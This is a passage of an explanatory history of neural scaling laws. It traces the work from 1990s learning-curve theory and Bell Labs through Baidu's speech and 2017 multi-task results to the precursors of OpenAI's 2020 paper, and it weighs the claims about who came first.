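# Who first knew about neural scaling laws: Baidu, OpenAI and DeepMind, 2014 to 2022

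## What is a neural scaling law, and who had measured one before 2017?

A neural scaling law is a measured pattern in how a neural network's error changes with the size of the network, the amount of data it learns from, and the computing power used to train it. Where such a law holds, researchers can train a handful of small networks, fit a line to the results, and estimate how well a much larger network will do before paying to train it.

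Three laboratories have the best-known claims to discovering neural scaling laws. Baidu, the Chinese search company, published evidence from several kinds of task in December 2017. OpenAI published laws for language models (systems that learn to predict text) in January 2020, and Google's sister laboratory DeepMind corrected OpenAI's advice on model size in March 2022. Physicists and statisticians had already derived formulas of the same shape around 1992, and by 1993 a group at Bell Labs was using fitted curves to decide which networks to train at length.

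### Loss, scale and the straight line

Loss measures a model's prediction error, so lower is better. A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word, averaged over a long stretch of text. A model that gave equal probability to each word in a 10,000-word vocabulary would have a loss of about 9.2. For other tasks, researchers often use a simpler measure of error, such as the share of images a network misclassifies.

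A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and their count, N, is the model's size. Tokens are the word pieces a language model learns from, and their count, D, is the amount of training data. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so C is roughly 6 × N × D. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

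A power law is a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. For loss L and data D it reads

L = α · D^β

where α is a constant and β, the exponent, is negative because loss falls as data grows. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = log α + β · log D

which is the equation of a straight line with slope β. On ordinary axes the same relation looks like a steep drop followed by a long, discouraging tail. On logarithmic axes equal distances stand for equal ratios: the step from one million words to two million is as wide as the step from one billion to two billion, and each step lowers the loss by the same fraction.

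In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured an exponent of −0.0656 for models that predict the next word. With that exponent, doubling the data multiplies the loss by 2^−0.0656, or about 0.956, a cut of 4.4%. Ten times the data cuts it by 14%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.0656), or about 39,000, times as much data. With an exponent of −0.5, it would take four times as much.

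The 39,000 is arithmetic, not a forecast. The Baidu measurements behind the exponent span only a 400-fold range of data, and nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss must have a floor that no amount of data removes. Researchers usually account for this floor by adding a constant γ to the formula, which gives L = α · D^β + γ. On logarithmic axes, this curve starts out straight and then flattens, unless γ is subtracted from the loss first.

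A learning curve is a plot of error against the amount of training data. Many practitioners also use the phrase for a plot of progress during a single training run, so older papers are easy to misread.

### What a laboratory can know, and when

People who argue about who discovered scaling laws often have different discoveries in mind. One is the scaling hypothesis, the belief that larger networks with more data and compute will keep gaining abilities. A researcher can correctly believe this without knowing whether ten times the data will cut the error by 5% or by 50%. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, calls "bigger is better" the mantra of modern machine learning, and treats the experiments that quantified it as a separate and later achievement.

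A scaling law, in the strict sense, is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data or compute. Anyone can check whether its predictions are wrong. But a scaling law doesn't necessarily show how best to spend a budget. If a group plots loss against data and picks the best model size at each point by trial and error, the results may fall on a straight line without showing whether to spend the next million dollars on more parameters or more tokens.

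Answering that last question requires an allocation rule, a formula for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. Since C is roughly 6 × N × D, doubling the model size on a fixed budget means halving the data, and one split between the two gives the lowest loss. The Kaplan rule, which OpenAI published in 2020, puts most extra compute into a larger model, while DeepMind's Chinchilla rule of 2022 increases model size and data in equal proportion. Both groups had fitted power laws, so a group can know the law and still get the allocation wrong.

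Dating the discovery of a scaling law is as hard as defining one, because a laboratory may notice a pattern in its own plots, begin to plan around it some months later, and publish after another year, or never. The time from first internal use to publication is the publication lag. Papers show only the publication date. Historians date the first observation and the first use largely from what participants recall, often years afterwards, and from second-hand reports, which are even weaker evidence.

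### Predictions from statistical physics

The review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) traces the learning curve to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 reported how many repetitions a person needs to memorise longer and longer lists of meaningless syllables. It dates the theory of learning curves for machines to 1965 at the latest. The work relevant to scaling laws came around 1992, when several groups applied statistical mechanics, the physics of very large numbers of particles, to neural networks. A network trained with some randomness can end up at any of many possible settings, with low-error settings more probable than high-error ones. Physicists already knew how to compute averages over distributions of this kind.

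Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, computed the probability ε that a machine makes a wrong decision on a new example after seeing t examples. With noiseless examples, ε falls as t^−1 if only one setting of the parameters is correct, and as t^−2 if a whole region of settings is correct. With noisy examples, ε falls as t^−1/2 for a deterministic machine. For a machine that answers at random according to learned probabilities, ε approaches a floor c, and the excess above c shrinks as t^−1. Under other assumptions, Kabashima and Shinomoto (1992), in *Learning Curves for Error Minimum and Maximum Likelihood Algorithms*, found that the excess error shrinks as t^−2/3 for a learner that minimises its mistakes.

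The differences between these exponents matter a great deal in practice:

| Exponent | Growth in data that halves the error (above any floor) |
|---|---|
| −2 | 1.4 times |
| −1 | 2 times |
| −2/3 | 2.8 times |
| −1/2 | 4 times |
| −0.0656 (Baidu, next-word prediction) | about 39,000 times |

Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, asked which networks should follow a power law. They found that smooth networks, with continuously varying weights and smooth responses, do so once the number of examples is large. Networks with abrupt responses or restricted weights may not, and some of them jump from poor to perfect performance at a certain number of examples. The three also concluded that the number of examples needed for a given improvement should generally grow in proportion to the number of adjustable weights, an early statement of a link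 between data and model size. They had already proposed a classification of learning curves in a conference paper, *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* (1991).

In *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993), Amari then proved that, for noiseless yes-or-no decisions, an entropy measure of the error approaches d/t whatever the network's architecture, where d is the number of adjustable parameters. Amari and Murata extended the result to noisy data in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion* (1993). The loss approaches H₀ + m/(2t) on new examples and H₀ − m/(2t) on the training examples, where H₀ is the lowest achievable loss and m is the number of parameters.

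Like the later laws for language models, this formula contains both model size and data, but in it more parameters mean a higher loss, not a lower one. This is because the theorists assumed that the network could already represent the truth exactly, so extra parameters would only add quantities to estimate. They were describing small networks with plenty of data. A modern language model is never large enough to capture everything in its text, so a bigger model helps.

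Someone who accepted the theory might still have drawn practical advice from it. Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari (1992), in *Learning Curves, Model Selection and Complexity of Neural Networks*, used the relation between the two losses to derive a criterion for choosing among models. The criterion loosely resembles an allocation rule because it weighs a model's complexity against the available examples, but it does not cover how to divide a compute budget.

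In the mid-1990s, Müller, Finke and colleagues tested Amari's law on neural networks in *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, using a CM5 parallel supercomputer. They already called their subject "scaling laws". They built a "teacher" network with random weights, had it label random inputs, and trained a "student" network of the same shape on up to 32,768 of these examples. For a student with 108 parameters, the law predicts that the loss plotted against 1/t has a slope of 108/2 = 54, and they measured 57. For a student with 212 parameters, they measured 104 against a predicted 106.

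The agreement held only beyond about 3,000 examples for the smaller network and 5,000 for the larger. At around 400 examples the smaller network's curve bent sharply as its hidden units stopped duplicating one another, and for a while after that the error fell faster than 1/t. So Müller and colleagues measured a scaling law in a neural network some two decades before Baidu, but their largest network had 256 parameters and their data were artificial. They said the next step was to take such measurements in a practical application.

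The theoretical exponents predicted results in real applications poorly, and Hutter explains why. In any model with a fixed number of parameters and more data than parameters, the error in each estimated parameter shrinks as n^−1/2, where n is the number of examples. A loss proportional to this error then falls as n^−1/2, and a loss proportional to its square falls as n^−1. Such a model cannot produce exponents closer to zero than −1/2. Hutter conjectures that those exponents require data of unbounded complexity, in which there is always something rare left to learn.

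His toy example is a learner that memorises every item it sees and errs only on new ones. If the frequency of the i-th most common item falls off as i^−(α+1), roughly as word frequencies do, the error falls as n^−β with β = α/(1+α). For α = 0.1, the exponent is about −0.09. The toy model came almost thirty years after the classical results, and nobody in 1992 had a comparable reason to expect such small exponents.

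Some contemporaries doubted that one or two exponents could cover every case. The standard worst-case theory of learning, which bounds the error for any possible data, gives exponents of −1 and −1/2. In 1994, *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, noted that physicists had found power laws with neither exponent, as well as sudden drops, and that some experimenters were fitting exponentials to their networks' curves. They deliberately built a theory that did not require the learning curve to follow a power law. All these theorists had a formula, which is more than the scaling hypothesis offers, but they had derived it for idealised machines. Predicting the error of a useful network required fitting the exponent to data.

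### Bell Labs extrapolates

Cortes, Jackel and colleagues did that in *Learning Curves* in 1993 at AT&T Bell Laboratories, for reasons that still apply. Training on a large database took so much computing time that fully training only a few of the many candidate classifiers could use up all that was available. They showed that the obvious shortcut, training every candidate on a small part of the data and keeping the best, can pick the wrong classifier because learning curves can cross. In their illustration, the best classifier at 10,000 examples is no longer the best once the database exceeds 15,000.

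Their alternative was to measure each candidate at several modest data sizes and extrapolate. They assumed that the error on test examples falls towards a floor a as the training set, of size l, grows, while the error on the training examples rises towards the same floor:

E_test = a + b/l^α  and  E_train = a − b/l^α

An unknown floor is what normally spoils a straight line on logarithmic axes, and they had a neat way round it. Adding the two errors gives 2a, a constant. Subtracting them gives 2b/l^α, a pure power law with no floor in it. On logarithmic axes the sum is a horizontal line and the difference is a line with slope −α, so a few cheap measurements yield the floor, the amplitude and the exponent together. (The symbol α is the exponent here, without its minus sign.)

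They first tried this on simple classifiers that separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, where measurements on up to 2,560 examples predicted the rest of the curve well. A harder test compared LeNet, a multi-layer network for recognising digits, with a new version that had additional feature maps (banks of pattern detectors). The full database held 60,000 digits, and training the new network on all of them would take three weeks. After training on 12,000 digits, the group could already see that the new network would do better than the old one, but not by how much. They fitted a curve through three data points, which predicted that the new network's error at 60,000 digits would be less than half the old one's. They then trained it on the full database, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

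This is a scaling law in the strict sense. Cortes and colleagues fitted it on small runs, checked it on a larger one, and used it to decide which of two networks should get three weeks of computer time. They did not have an allocation rule, because the size of each network was fixed before the fitting began. The paper describes the decision, so the law was published soon after its first use. The date is not entirely settled, since Viering and Loog give the year as 1994.

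Their exponents fell between ½ and 1, the range the physicists had calculated. But they also noticed that harder tasks had smaller exponents as well as higher floors, which no theory of the time explained. In hindsight, that looks like a hint of the much smaller exponents to come, since predicting English text is far harder than telling a 3 from an 8, but the evidence came from only three tasks and one kind of simple classifier.

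Viering and Loog collect studies that fitted learning curves in other settings, and not all of them arrived at a power law. Frey and Fisher found that a power law fitted decision trees best on 12 of 14 datasets, and Kolachina and colleagues preferred one for machine translation after comparing several formulas in 30 settings. But one study of small neural networks found exponential curves for problems with binary inputs and power laws for those with real-valued inputs, and a survey of 121 datasets with a decision-tree learner favoured an exponential. A reader of this literature in 2016 would have had good reason to try a power law first, but much less reason to expect the same form in translation, speech and images alike.

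### A billion words, and a very large set of images

Banko and Brill, who worked at Microsoft Research, wanted a better grammar checker. Before developing cleverer algorithms, they tested what would happen if they trained existing ones on far more text, and reported the results in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001). The task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principle" and "principal". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so they didn't need to pay for labelled data.

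They assembled a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times more than anyone had previously used for this problem. They trained four simple learning algorithms on growing portions of it, from one million words to the full billion, and tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Accuracy was still climbing at a billion words, and the curves looked "log-linear", meaning that each tenfold increase in data added about the same number of percentage points. Between a million words and a billion, accuracy rose from 96.2% to 98.8% for "then" and "than", and from 81.8% to 90.2% for "among" and "between".

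A thousandfold increase in data cut the error rate by a factor of three in one case and by less than two in the other. A power law through those pairs of points would have exponents of about −0.16 and −0.09, well outside the range expected from theory or the Bell Labs work. But Banko and Brill didn't calculate exponents or fit a formula, and almost any curve can be fitted to two points. Sixteen years later, Hestness and colleagues observed that the results appear to follow a power law.

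Banko and Brill had strong evidence for the part of the scaling hypothesis that concerns data. On that basis, they urged their field to put more effort into building larger annotated collections and less into comparing algorithms on small ones. They also plotted how the learners' stored representations grew with the amount of training text, which relates model size to data. This is not an allocation rule, because the size was a by-product of training and not something they chose under a budget. They also found that more data did not always help, since accuracy improved for a while and then declined when they let the learners label new text for themselves.

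The last important measurement before Baidu's paper came from Google, also in 2017. Sun and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on a very large internal collection of pictures and concluded that performance "increases logarithmically based on volume of training data size". Hestness and colleagues quote this conclusion and call it curious. Viering and Loog also doubt it, because a logarithm grows without limit but the score used, mean average precision, has a maximum, so the formula must break down somewhere. Sun and colleagues went beyond the bare scaling hypothesis by proposing a shape for the curve, but it was probably the wrong shape, and they had no allocation rule.

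The mistake was easy to make because a power law and a logarithm nearly coincide when the exponent is close to zero, where n^−β is approximately 1 − β · ln n. With Baidu's exponent of −0.0656, ten times the data leaves 86.0% of the loss under the power law and 84.9% under the logarithm, a gap that noise in a few training runs could easily hide. At a thousand times the data, 64% and 55% remain. Telling the two apart requires a wide range of data sizes or a formal comparison of the fits, and Viering and Loog complain that the early studies of deep networks gave plots but no formal comparison.

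## What did Baidu find, and when did its researchers know it?

Earlier groups had fitted learning curves to one task at a time. For the December 2017 paper, Hestness and colleagues at Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab ran the same experiment on translation, text prediction, image recognition and speech recognition. They used about 50 years of GPU time (GPUs are the processors on which most networks train) and found a power law in each task. The lab's speech researchers had published one such law two years earlier.

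### The experiment

A network can stop improving because it has too little data or because it has too few parameters to learn more from the data it has. Training one network on more and more data makes it hard to tell these causes apart, so the Baidu team searched for the best network size at each amount of data.

For each task, they took a leading design and reproduced its published results on a large dataset. They shuffled the dataset and cut it into portions they called shards, each about twice as large as the one before (0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, 0.4% and so on). The largest shard was 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. They tested every network on the same examples, which no shard contained. On the smallest shard, they trained many versions of the network, with different numbers of layers and units, and kept the version with the lowest error. They used its size as a starting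 guess for the next shard, where they trained a new set of candidates, and repeated the process for each larger shard. In most cases they also tuned the training settings, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. The scaling law is the line through the lowest errors from each shard.

Their German-to-English translation experiments show why the search matters. They first trained two networks of fixed size, with 17 million and 48 million parameters. As the training data grew, each network's error followed a power law plus a constant, which was the error at which that network ran out of capacity. The exponents were −0.36 and −0.30, but they describe only the error above that constant. When they took the best network at each data size, the error followed a power law without a constant over a wider range of data sizes, with an exponent of about −0.128.

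| Task | Type of network | Exponent | Cut in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating German into English | LSTM with attention | −0.128 | 26% |
| Predicting the next word | LSTM | −0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting the next word | Recurrent highway network | −0.070 | 15% |
| Predicting the next character | Recurrent highway network | −0.094 | 19% |
| Naming the object in a picture | ResNet | −0.309 | 51% |
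| Transcribing speech | Deep Speech 2 | −0.299 | 50% |
| Transcribing speech | Attention model | −0.296 | 49% |

LSTMs and recurrent highway networks are recurrent, so they read a sequence in order and carry a memory from one step to the next. ResNets are very deep networks for images.

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the team measured error differently from task to task, and the exponent depends on the measure as well as the task. When they applied several measures to the same image networks, the share of wrong first guesses fell with an exponent of −0.309, the loss with −0.35, and the share of images whose correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses with −0.488. Still, the choice of measure does not easily explain the wide gap between language and the other tasks, and nearly all the exponents were closer to zero than theory had predicted. In an appendix,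 the team proved that the error of a simple program that estimates a coin's bias by counting tosses does follow the theoretical −0.5.

They also plotted the size of each winning network against the size of its shard and again found a power law. For most of the word models the exponent was about 0.69, so ten times the data needed 4.9 times the parameters. For images it was 0.573, or 3.7 times the parameters. Character models had higher exponents, 0.78 or 0.92 depending on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. In all these cases the best model grew more slowly than the data. For speech the team had tried too few sizes to fit a meaningful trend.

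Baidu's researchers announced the results in a blog post, which the investment site ETF Trends reprinted. They said they were most surprised that, for a given task, different model designs learned at the same relative rate. A better design lowered the error but didn't change how quickly it fell as training data increased. Word models with four LSTM layers did about 1.5% worse than those with two, but both gained equally from extra data. Changing the optimiser lowered the character models' error by about 5% but barely changed how quickly it fell with more data.

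A shared slope would remove the problem of crossing curves that Cortes and colleagues had met at Bell Labs, because parallel lines don't cross. A researcher could then compare rival designs on a small dataset and expect the ranking to hold on larger ones. Hestness and colleagues recommended this but warned that the small dataset must be large enough. Their image networks did no better than guessing until they had about 25 pictures of each kind of object, and a badly tuned network could stay at that level with far more. The recommendation rests on very few comparisons, with at most two or three designs per task.

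### What the paper did not contain

The team wrote a good deal about computing power and argued that each faster generation of chips should bring a predictable gain in accuracy. They inferred this from their curves for data and model size, and never plotted loss against compute.

They had no allocation rule either, though a hasty reader could extract something that looks like one. Take the growth rate for word models, N ∝ D^0.69, and combine it with C ≈ 6 × N × D. If the number of passes through the data stays the same, compute grows as D^1.69, which gives

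N ∝ C^0.41  and  D ∝ C^0.59

With ten times the compute, a laboratory would then use 2.6 times the parameters and 3.9 times the data. Under the Kaplan rule, the model would instead grow faster than the data.

The Baidu team looked for the network that did best on a fixed amount of data, regardless of training cost. The best network for 100 million words may be the wrong one to train if the same budget could train a smaller network on a billion words.

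The paper also doesn't cover transformers, the design behind OpenAI's GPT models, which processes all the words of a passage together instead of in order. Google researchers had introduced it only six months before, so the omission is understandable, but it leaves the claim about slopes untested on the design that mattered most. Dario Amodei, who worked at Baidu before OpenAI and now runs the AI company Anthropic, doubts that the claim extends to transformers. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that LSTMs and other recurrent networks would have a different slope, because recurrent networks are poor at using words from far back in a text (Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*).

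### The first power law in print

The earliest dated evidence that anyone at Baidu knew of a scaling law comes from December 2015. In *Deep Speech 2*, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) described a network that transcribed English or Mandarin speech. To test how much more data helped, they drew random samples from 11,940 hours of transcribed English, trained a 68-million-parameter network on each, and measured the share of words it got wrong on two sets of test recordings, one ordinary and one noisy.

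| Hours of training speech | Word errors, ordinary recordings | Word errors, noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | 50.97% |
| 1,200 | 13.80% | 22.99% |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | 20.41% |
| 6,000 | 9.51% | 15.90% |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | 13.59% |

Baidu's researchers wrote that the error rate "decreases with a power law", by about 40% for each tenfold increase in data. They concluded that a speech system would keep improving if it were trained on more transcribed speech.

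The figures fit the description only loosely. The errors fell by about 40% on both sets from 1,200 hours to 12,000, but by 53% and 55% from 120 hours to 1,200. The points bend on logarithmic axes, so a straight line is only a rough summary. The network's fixed size or some difficulty in training it may explain this. Hestness's team later found that networks of the Deep Speech 2 type deviated from the power law on the larger shards. When they searched for the best size at each step, they got an exponent of −0.299, compared with the −0.22 that corresponds to the 40% figure.

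Amodei and colleagues also varied model size. Using the full dataset and one type of network, they cut the error rate on ordinary recordings from 10.59% to 7.78% by increasing the model from 18 million to 100 million parameters. They reported that performance improved consistently with size, but did not fit a formula to these numbers. They used the largest network for their remaining English results.

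By the end of 2015, the lab had reported that performance on one task, speech recognition, improved as a power law in the amount of training data, and had seen larger models do better. Greg Diamos and Sharan Narang co-wrote both *Deep Speech 2* and the 2017 paper, which cites the speech result as an earlier case of power-law gains.

### What Diamos and Amodei remember

Everything known about the work before December 2015 comes from memory. Diamos, a computer engineer who went on to run a large group at the lab, told his story in March 2024 on a podcast from the software company Nutanix (*Creating AI to Give People Superpowers*, 2024). He says the work began around 2014 or 2015, when Baidu was preparing its first speech product to use deep learning. Jesse Engel, a materials scientist who had joined the lab, was running sweeps, which meant training the system repeatedly while changing one setting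 at a time. One of his plots seemed to show a simple relation between the system's accuracy, the amount of data and the size of the network.

After the speech project succeeded, Diamos inherited a group of about 40 researchers and chose to have them work on Engel's plot, because it was the most interesting thing he had seen. By his account, the group spent about a year trying to reproduce the effect on images, on other speech systems and on language models, and "absolutely could not break it". Diamos says they published the result in 2016.

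That date is wrong by a year or more, since the paper came out in December 2017. The mistake is understandable after so long and has little effect on the rest of his account. If the year of testing followed *Deep Speech 2*, as the order of his story suggests, it fell somewhere in 2016 and 2017. The amount of computing is also plausible, since 50 GPUs running for a year provide 50 years of GPU time, and the lab was already using 8 or 16 to train a single speech network. But the mistake is a reason to treat "2014, 2015" as only a rough period. *Deep Speech 2* lists Engel as an author, which supports his part in the story, but the names are in alphabetical order, so they don't show who made the plot.

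Amodei gave Patel a different account. He said he came to Baidu from another field to join the group of Andrew Ng, the Stanford researcher who led Baidu's AI work. The lab had plenty of data and GPUs, and its only instruction was to build the best speech recogniser it could. Amodei tried the simplest experiments he could think of. He added layers to the network, trained it for longer, and added new data while repeating the old data less. He saw "very consistent patterns". He calls this beginner's luck, and thinks an academic researcher would have been under pressure to come up with something clever and new.

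On another podcast in November 2024, Amodei reportedly dated the work to late 2014 and said he had noticed the models improve with more data, greater size and longer training. Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?* contains a reworded version of the news report on his remarks.

Diamos credits the discovery to Engel's sweep, while Amodei describes adjusting the settings himself. They could both be right, since more than 30 people worked on *Deep Speech 2* and several of them probably trained networks of different sizes and noticed the same thing. Both men were speaking about nine years later, and each had some interest in the story, since Diamos had co-founded an AI company and Amodei's reputation rests partly on having foreseen scaling. The published tables show the regular gains from more data and larger networks that both men describe, but not the month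 when anyone first noticed them.

The two accounts differ more importantly on how much the researchers understood. Diamos says that his group grasped the implications, and that Amodei in particular "really got it". Amodei says he at first assumed the pattern held only for speech, or for a narrow class of models. He says he came to see it as general gradually between 2014 and 2017, as Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, persuaded him and as he saw the same pattern in video games and robotics. Amodei is the better witness on this point, because he is describing his own state of mind and his version is less flattering to him than Diamos's. He also apparently missed the year of testing, since a Chinese profile, 虎嗅网's *百度最狠前员工* (2026), dates his departure to the end of 2015, and his name is not on the resulting paper.

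If these memories are roughly right, Baidu published the speech result about a year after finding it, and the wider result two or three years after the first plot. The team spent much of that longer period checking whether the wider result was true. There is no sign that Baidu held anything back for commercial advantage.

### How Baidu used the result

The Baidu team first used the line to check its own experiments. When the word models began to depart from the line at 10% of the dataset, and the character models at 2%, the team took the gap as a sign of poor tuning. They increased the learning rate and the number of examples per training step, which closed much of the gap. Hestness and colleagues recommended this check to others for finding faults in training.

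Most of their other advice was for people who buy data and design computers. A company could use its learning curve to estimate how much data it would need to reach a given accuracy. A chip designer could estimate how much a faster chip would improve accuracy, and compare that with the cost of other components. Designers could also judge shortcuts such as arithmetic with fewer digits, which speeds up training but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The team argued that the lost accuracy might be easy to recover if the time saved allowed a larger model and more data.

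This emphasis reflects the researchers' backgrounds. The paper's lead author, Joel Hestness, had studied processors and memory systems before he came to Baidu, and Diamos was a computer engineer. In *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)*, presented at an industry conference in San Francisco in September 2018, Hestness described the laws as a way to predict both the accuracy and the training time of larger models. He also made a new observation, that larger models need fewer steps to reach a given accuracy, so training time stays roughly constant as models grow. This was a step towards a law in compute, since it relates model size to training time as well as to the final error. In *Have a Larger Cake and Eat it Faster Too*, from the same period, Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos studied how model size affects training time and accuracy, again with hardware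 designers in mind.

The most ambitious use came from Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*. They asked what it would take to reach the accuracy that experts wanted for each task, and ran the learning curves backwards to find out. If the error must fall from ε₁ to ε₂, and β is the exponent, the data must grow by a factor of

(ε₁/ε₂)^(1/|β|)

For word models, the best published loss was 3.37 and the target was 2.48, about a quarter lower. With an exponent of −0.066 relating loss to data, reaching the target would take about 100 times the data. The law for model size then implies 23 times the parameters. Finally, Baidu's researchers estimated how long one pass through the data would take on a single accelerator, a chip used to train neural networks. They assumed a chip similar to Nvidia's V100 but with unlimited memory.

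| Task | Growth in data | Growth in model | Parameters needed | One pass on one accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | 100 times | 23 times | 23.8 billion | 84 years |
| Next character | 971 times | 456 times | 146 billion | 9,600 years |
| Translation | 750 times | 90 times | 18.9 billion | 44 years |
| Speech | 33 times | 6.6 times | 727 million | 93 days |
| Images | 81 times | 12 times | 732 million | 84 days |

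The three researchers used a scaling law to predict that models would "easily reach into the 100s of billions of parameters". The forecast was very good: OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion. Their advice that chip makers provide much more memory for recurrent networks has held up less well, because it assumed that language models would remain recurrent.

### Why Baidu built no giant language model

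Baidu's researchers had published a rough estimate of how large a language model would have to be. Neither Diamos nor Amodei explains why the company didn't then build a model that size, and the evidence about its reasons is indirect.

The amount of computation required is one plausible reason. On one accelerator, each pass through the data would have taken about three months for speech or images, and decades or millennia for language. A hundred accelerators would have cut the time for speech or images to less than a day. Anyone choosing projects from that table would have put those two first. But the same paper also shows that language was not out of reach. Hestness and colleagues worked through a version of the word model that needed less computation, and estimated that 2,048 accelerators, each holding part of the model, could make a pass through 77 billion words in 7.2 days while using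 only 14.5% of their arithmetic capacity. That pass would have taken about 350,000 accelerator-hours, which would have been expensive for a research group, but a company of Baidu's size could have afforded it.

The researchers also had a modest use in mind for language models. Diamos recalls that speech recognisers used them "basically as a spell check". It would be hard to justify a model with 24 billion parameters for that purpose. The scaling hypothesis would have been a reason to build one anyway, but Baidu's curves could not establish it because they predicted only a model's loss, not what else it could do. Amodei told Patel that Alec Radford's work on GPT-1 convinced him about language. GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, could take on many other tasks after a little extra training. Amodei had left Baidu by then.

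Office politics may have mattered too, though the evidence is weaker. According to *Anthropic创始人，到底在“百度”经历了什么？* (成, 2026), a history from the Chinese technology site Leiphone based partly on unnamed insiders, the Silicon Valley lab competed with engineers in Baidu's search division in Beijing. The engineers had recordings from real users, which the lab struggled to get. The engineers narrowly won an internal speech recognition test, but Ng's side ended up in charge of both teams. Even then, by this account, Deep Speech never replaced the existing system on a large scale. Ng left in March 2017, and a few months later Baidu merged the lab into its self-driving unit and other departments.

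If so, the scaling paper came out after its authors had lost their most powerful sponsor, which would help explain why nobody at Baidu acted on it. But the merger can't have been as complete as that suggests, because Hestness still listed the Silicon Valley AI Lab as his employer in September 2018. The shortage of user recordings would also have mattered much less for a language model, which can learn from public text, as the team's own word models did.

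### The argument over priority

The question of who came first reached the general press in late 2024, when many people were asking whether scaling had stopped working. In November, TIME's *Is AI Progress Slowing Down* credited Baidu with demonstrating in 2017 that more data and computing power bring predictable improvement, and OpenAI with noticing the same trend and coining the term "scaling laws" in 2020. Neither credit is quite accurate, because the Baidu paper has no measured law for computing power, and Müller and colleagues had used the term for neural networks in the 1990s. The news report that Sensi Tech Hub reposted appeared soon afterwards and described a revived debate over whether Baidu had laid the theoretical groundwork for large models before OpenAI did. Its main evidence was Amodei's remark about late 2014.

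The published record is a much stronger argument for Baidu than that remark, which is an OpenAI co-author's recollection of first seeing the effect at Baidu, in speech recognition. Baidu's researchers stated a power law in data in December 2015. In December 2017, more than two years before OpenAI's paper, they showed that the same form held for four kinds of task, including language. They also measured how model size should grow with data, and by 2019 they had used the laws to forecast models with over a hundred billion parameters. OpenAI therefore did not discover the power-law relation between data and loss in neural language models.

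OpenAI's defenders can answer that building GPT-3 required a scaling law for compute, a rule for allocating that compute and measurements on transformers, not a relation between data and loss. Baidu had none of those three. Its researchers had also laid no theoretical groundwork; they insisted that their results were empirical and asked theorists to explain them. Hestness and colleagues claimed only to be the first to measure such trends across a broad range of tasks and models, a narrower and more defensible claim than some of Baidu's admirers have since made for them.

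Baidu is a Chinese company, but the lab was in California and its leader came from Stanford, so the national framing adds little. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, 虎嗅网 again traced scaling laws to Amodei's year at Baidu, and described a smooth curve that appeared as the lab increased model, data and compute together. The tables in *Deep Speech 2* show only the results of using more data with a network of fixed size, and then larger networks with a fixed amount of data.

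## What did OpenAI's 2020 paper add?

When OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020, many parts of them were already public. Baidu had reported a power law relating a language model's error to the amount of training data, and a rough forecast of how large those models would become. In 2019, two small academic projects studied how to divide a compute budget and how error depends on model size and data together, both questions that Baidu had left open.

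### What was public by late 2019

Language models of the period usually trained on the same text many times. In June 2019, Komatsuzaki (2019) argued in *One Epoch Is All You Need* that this wasted compute and that a model should see only fresh text throughout training. He worked at Georgia Tech with a single GPU. He trained transformers with 18, 45 and 128 million parameters and compared their losses at equal compute. The smallest model had the lowest loss at first, then the middle one, then the largest. From the points where the loss curves crossed, he concluded that the best ratio lay between 1.8 and 11.5 tokens per parameter, and recommended about 5.

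A fixed ratio of training data to model size is a rule for allocating compute. Both grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each becomes about 3.2 times as large. DeepMind's later Chinchilla rule has the same form, with a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Komatsuzaki had data from only three model sizes and treated his ratio as a rule of thumb, but he had asked the right question, how to balance model size against length of training. He pointed out that Baidu's researchers had not looked at this trade-off.

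The other project came from MIT in September 2019. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, wanted one formula that would give the error for any combination of model size and data. At its core is a sum:

E = a/D^α + b/N^β + c

The first term is the error due to limited data, the second is the error due to limited model size, and c is the minimum error. If the model grows while the data stay fixed, the second term approaches zero and the error levels off at a/D^α + c. Baidu's team had seen plateaus like this in their translation networks, but had no formula relating the height of the plateau to both data and model size.

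The sum fails for tiny networks and datasets, where it grows without limit although a real network can do no worse than guess. So the MIT group put it inside a second formula:

error = ε₀ · E / √(E² + η²)

This is close to ε₀, the error from guessing, when E is large, and nearly proportional to E when E is small. The constant η sets where the transition happens. They chose this form for convenience and had no theory behind it.

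They fitted the formula separately to six image datasets and three collections of text. For each, they trained 42 to 49 combinations of network and data, repeatedly halving the data and cutting the network to a quarter of its size. They mostly changed only the network's width and kept every other setting fixed. This deliberately avoided Baidu's compute-intensive search for the best network at every data size. They then used least squares to estimate the formula's five or six unknown constants. When they fitted the formula to nine-tenths of the combinations and predicted the rest, their predictions were off by less than 1% on average for every dataset.

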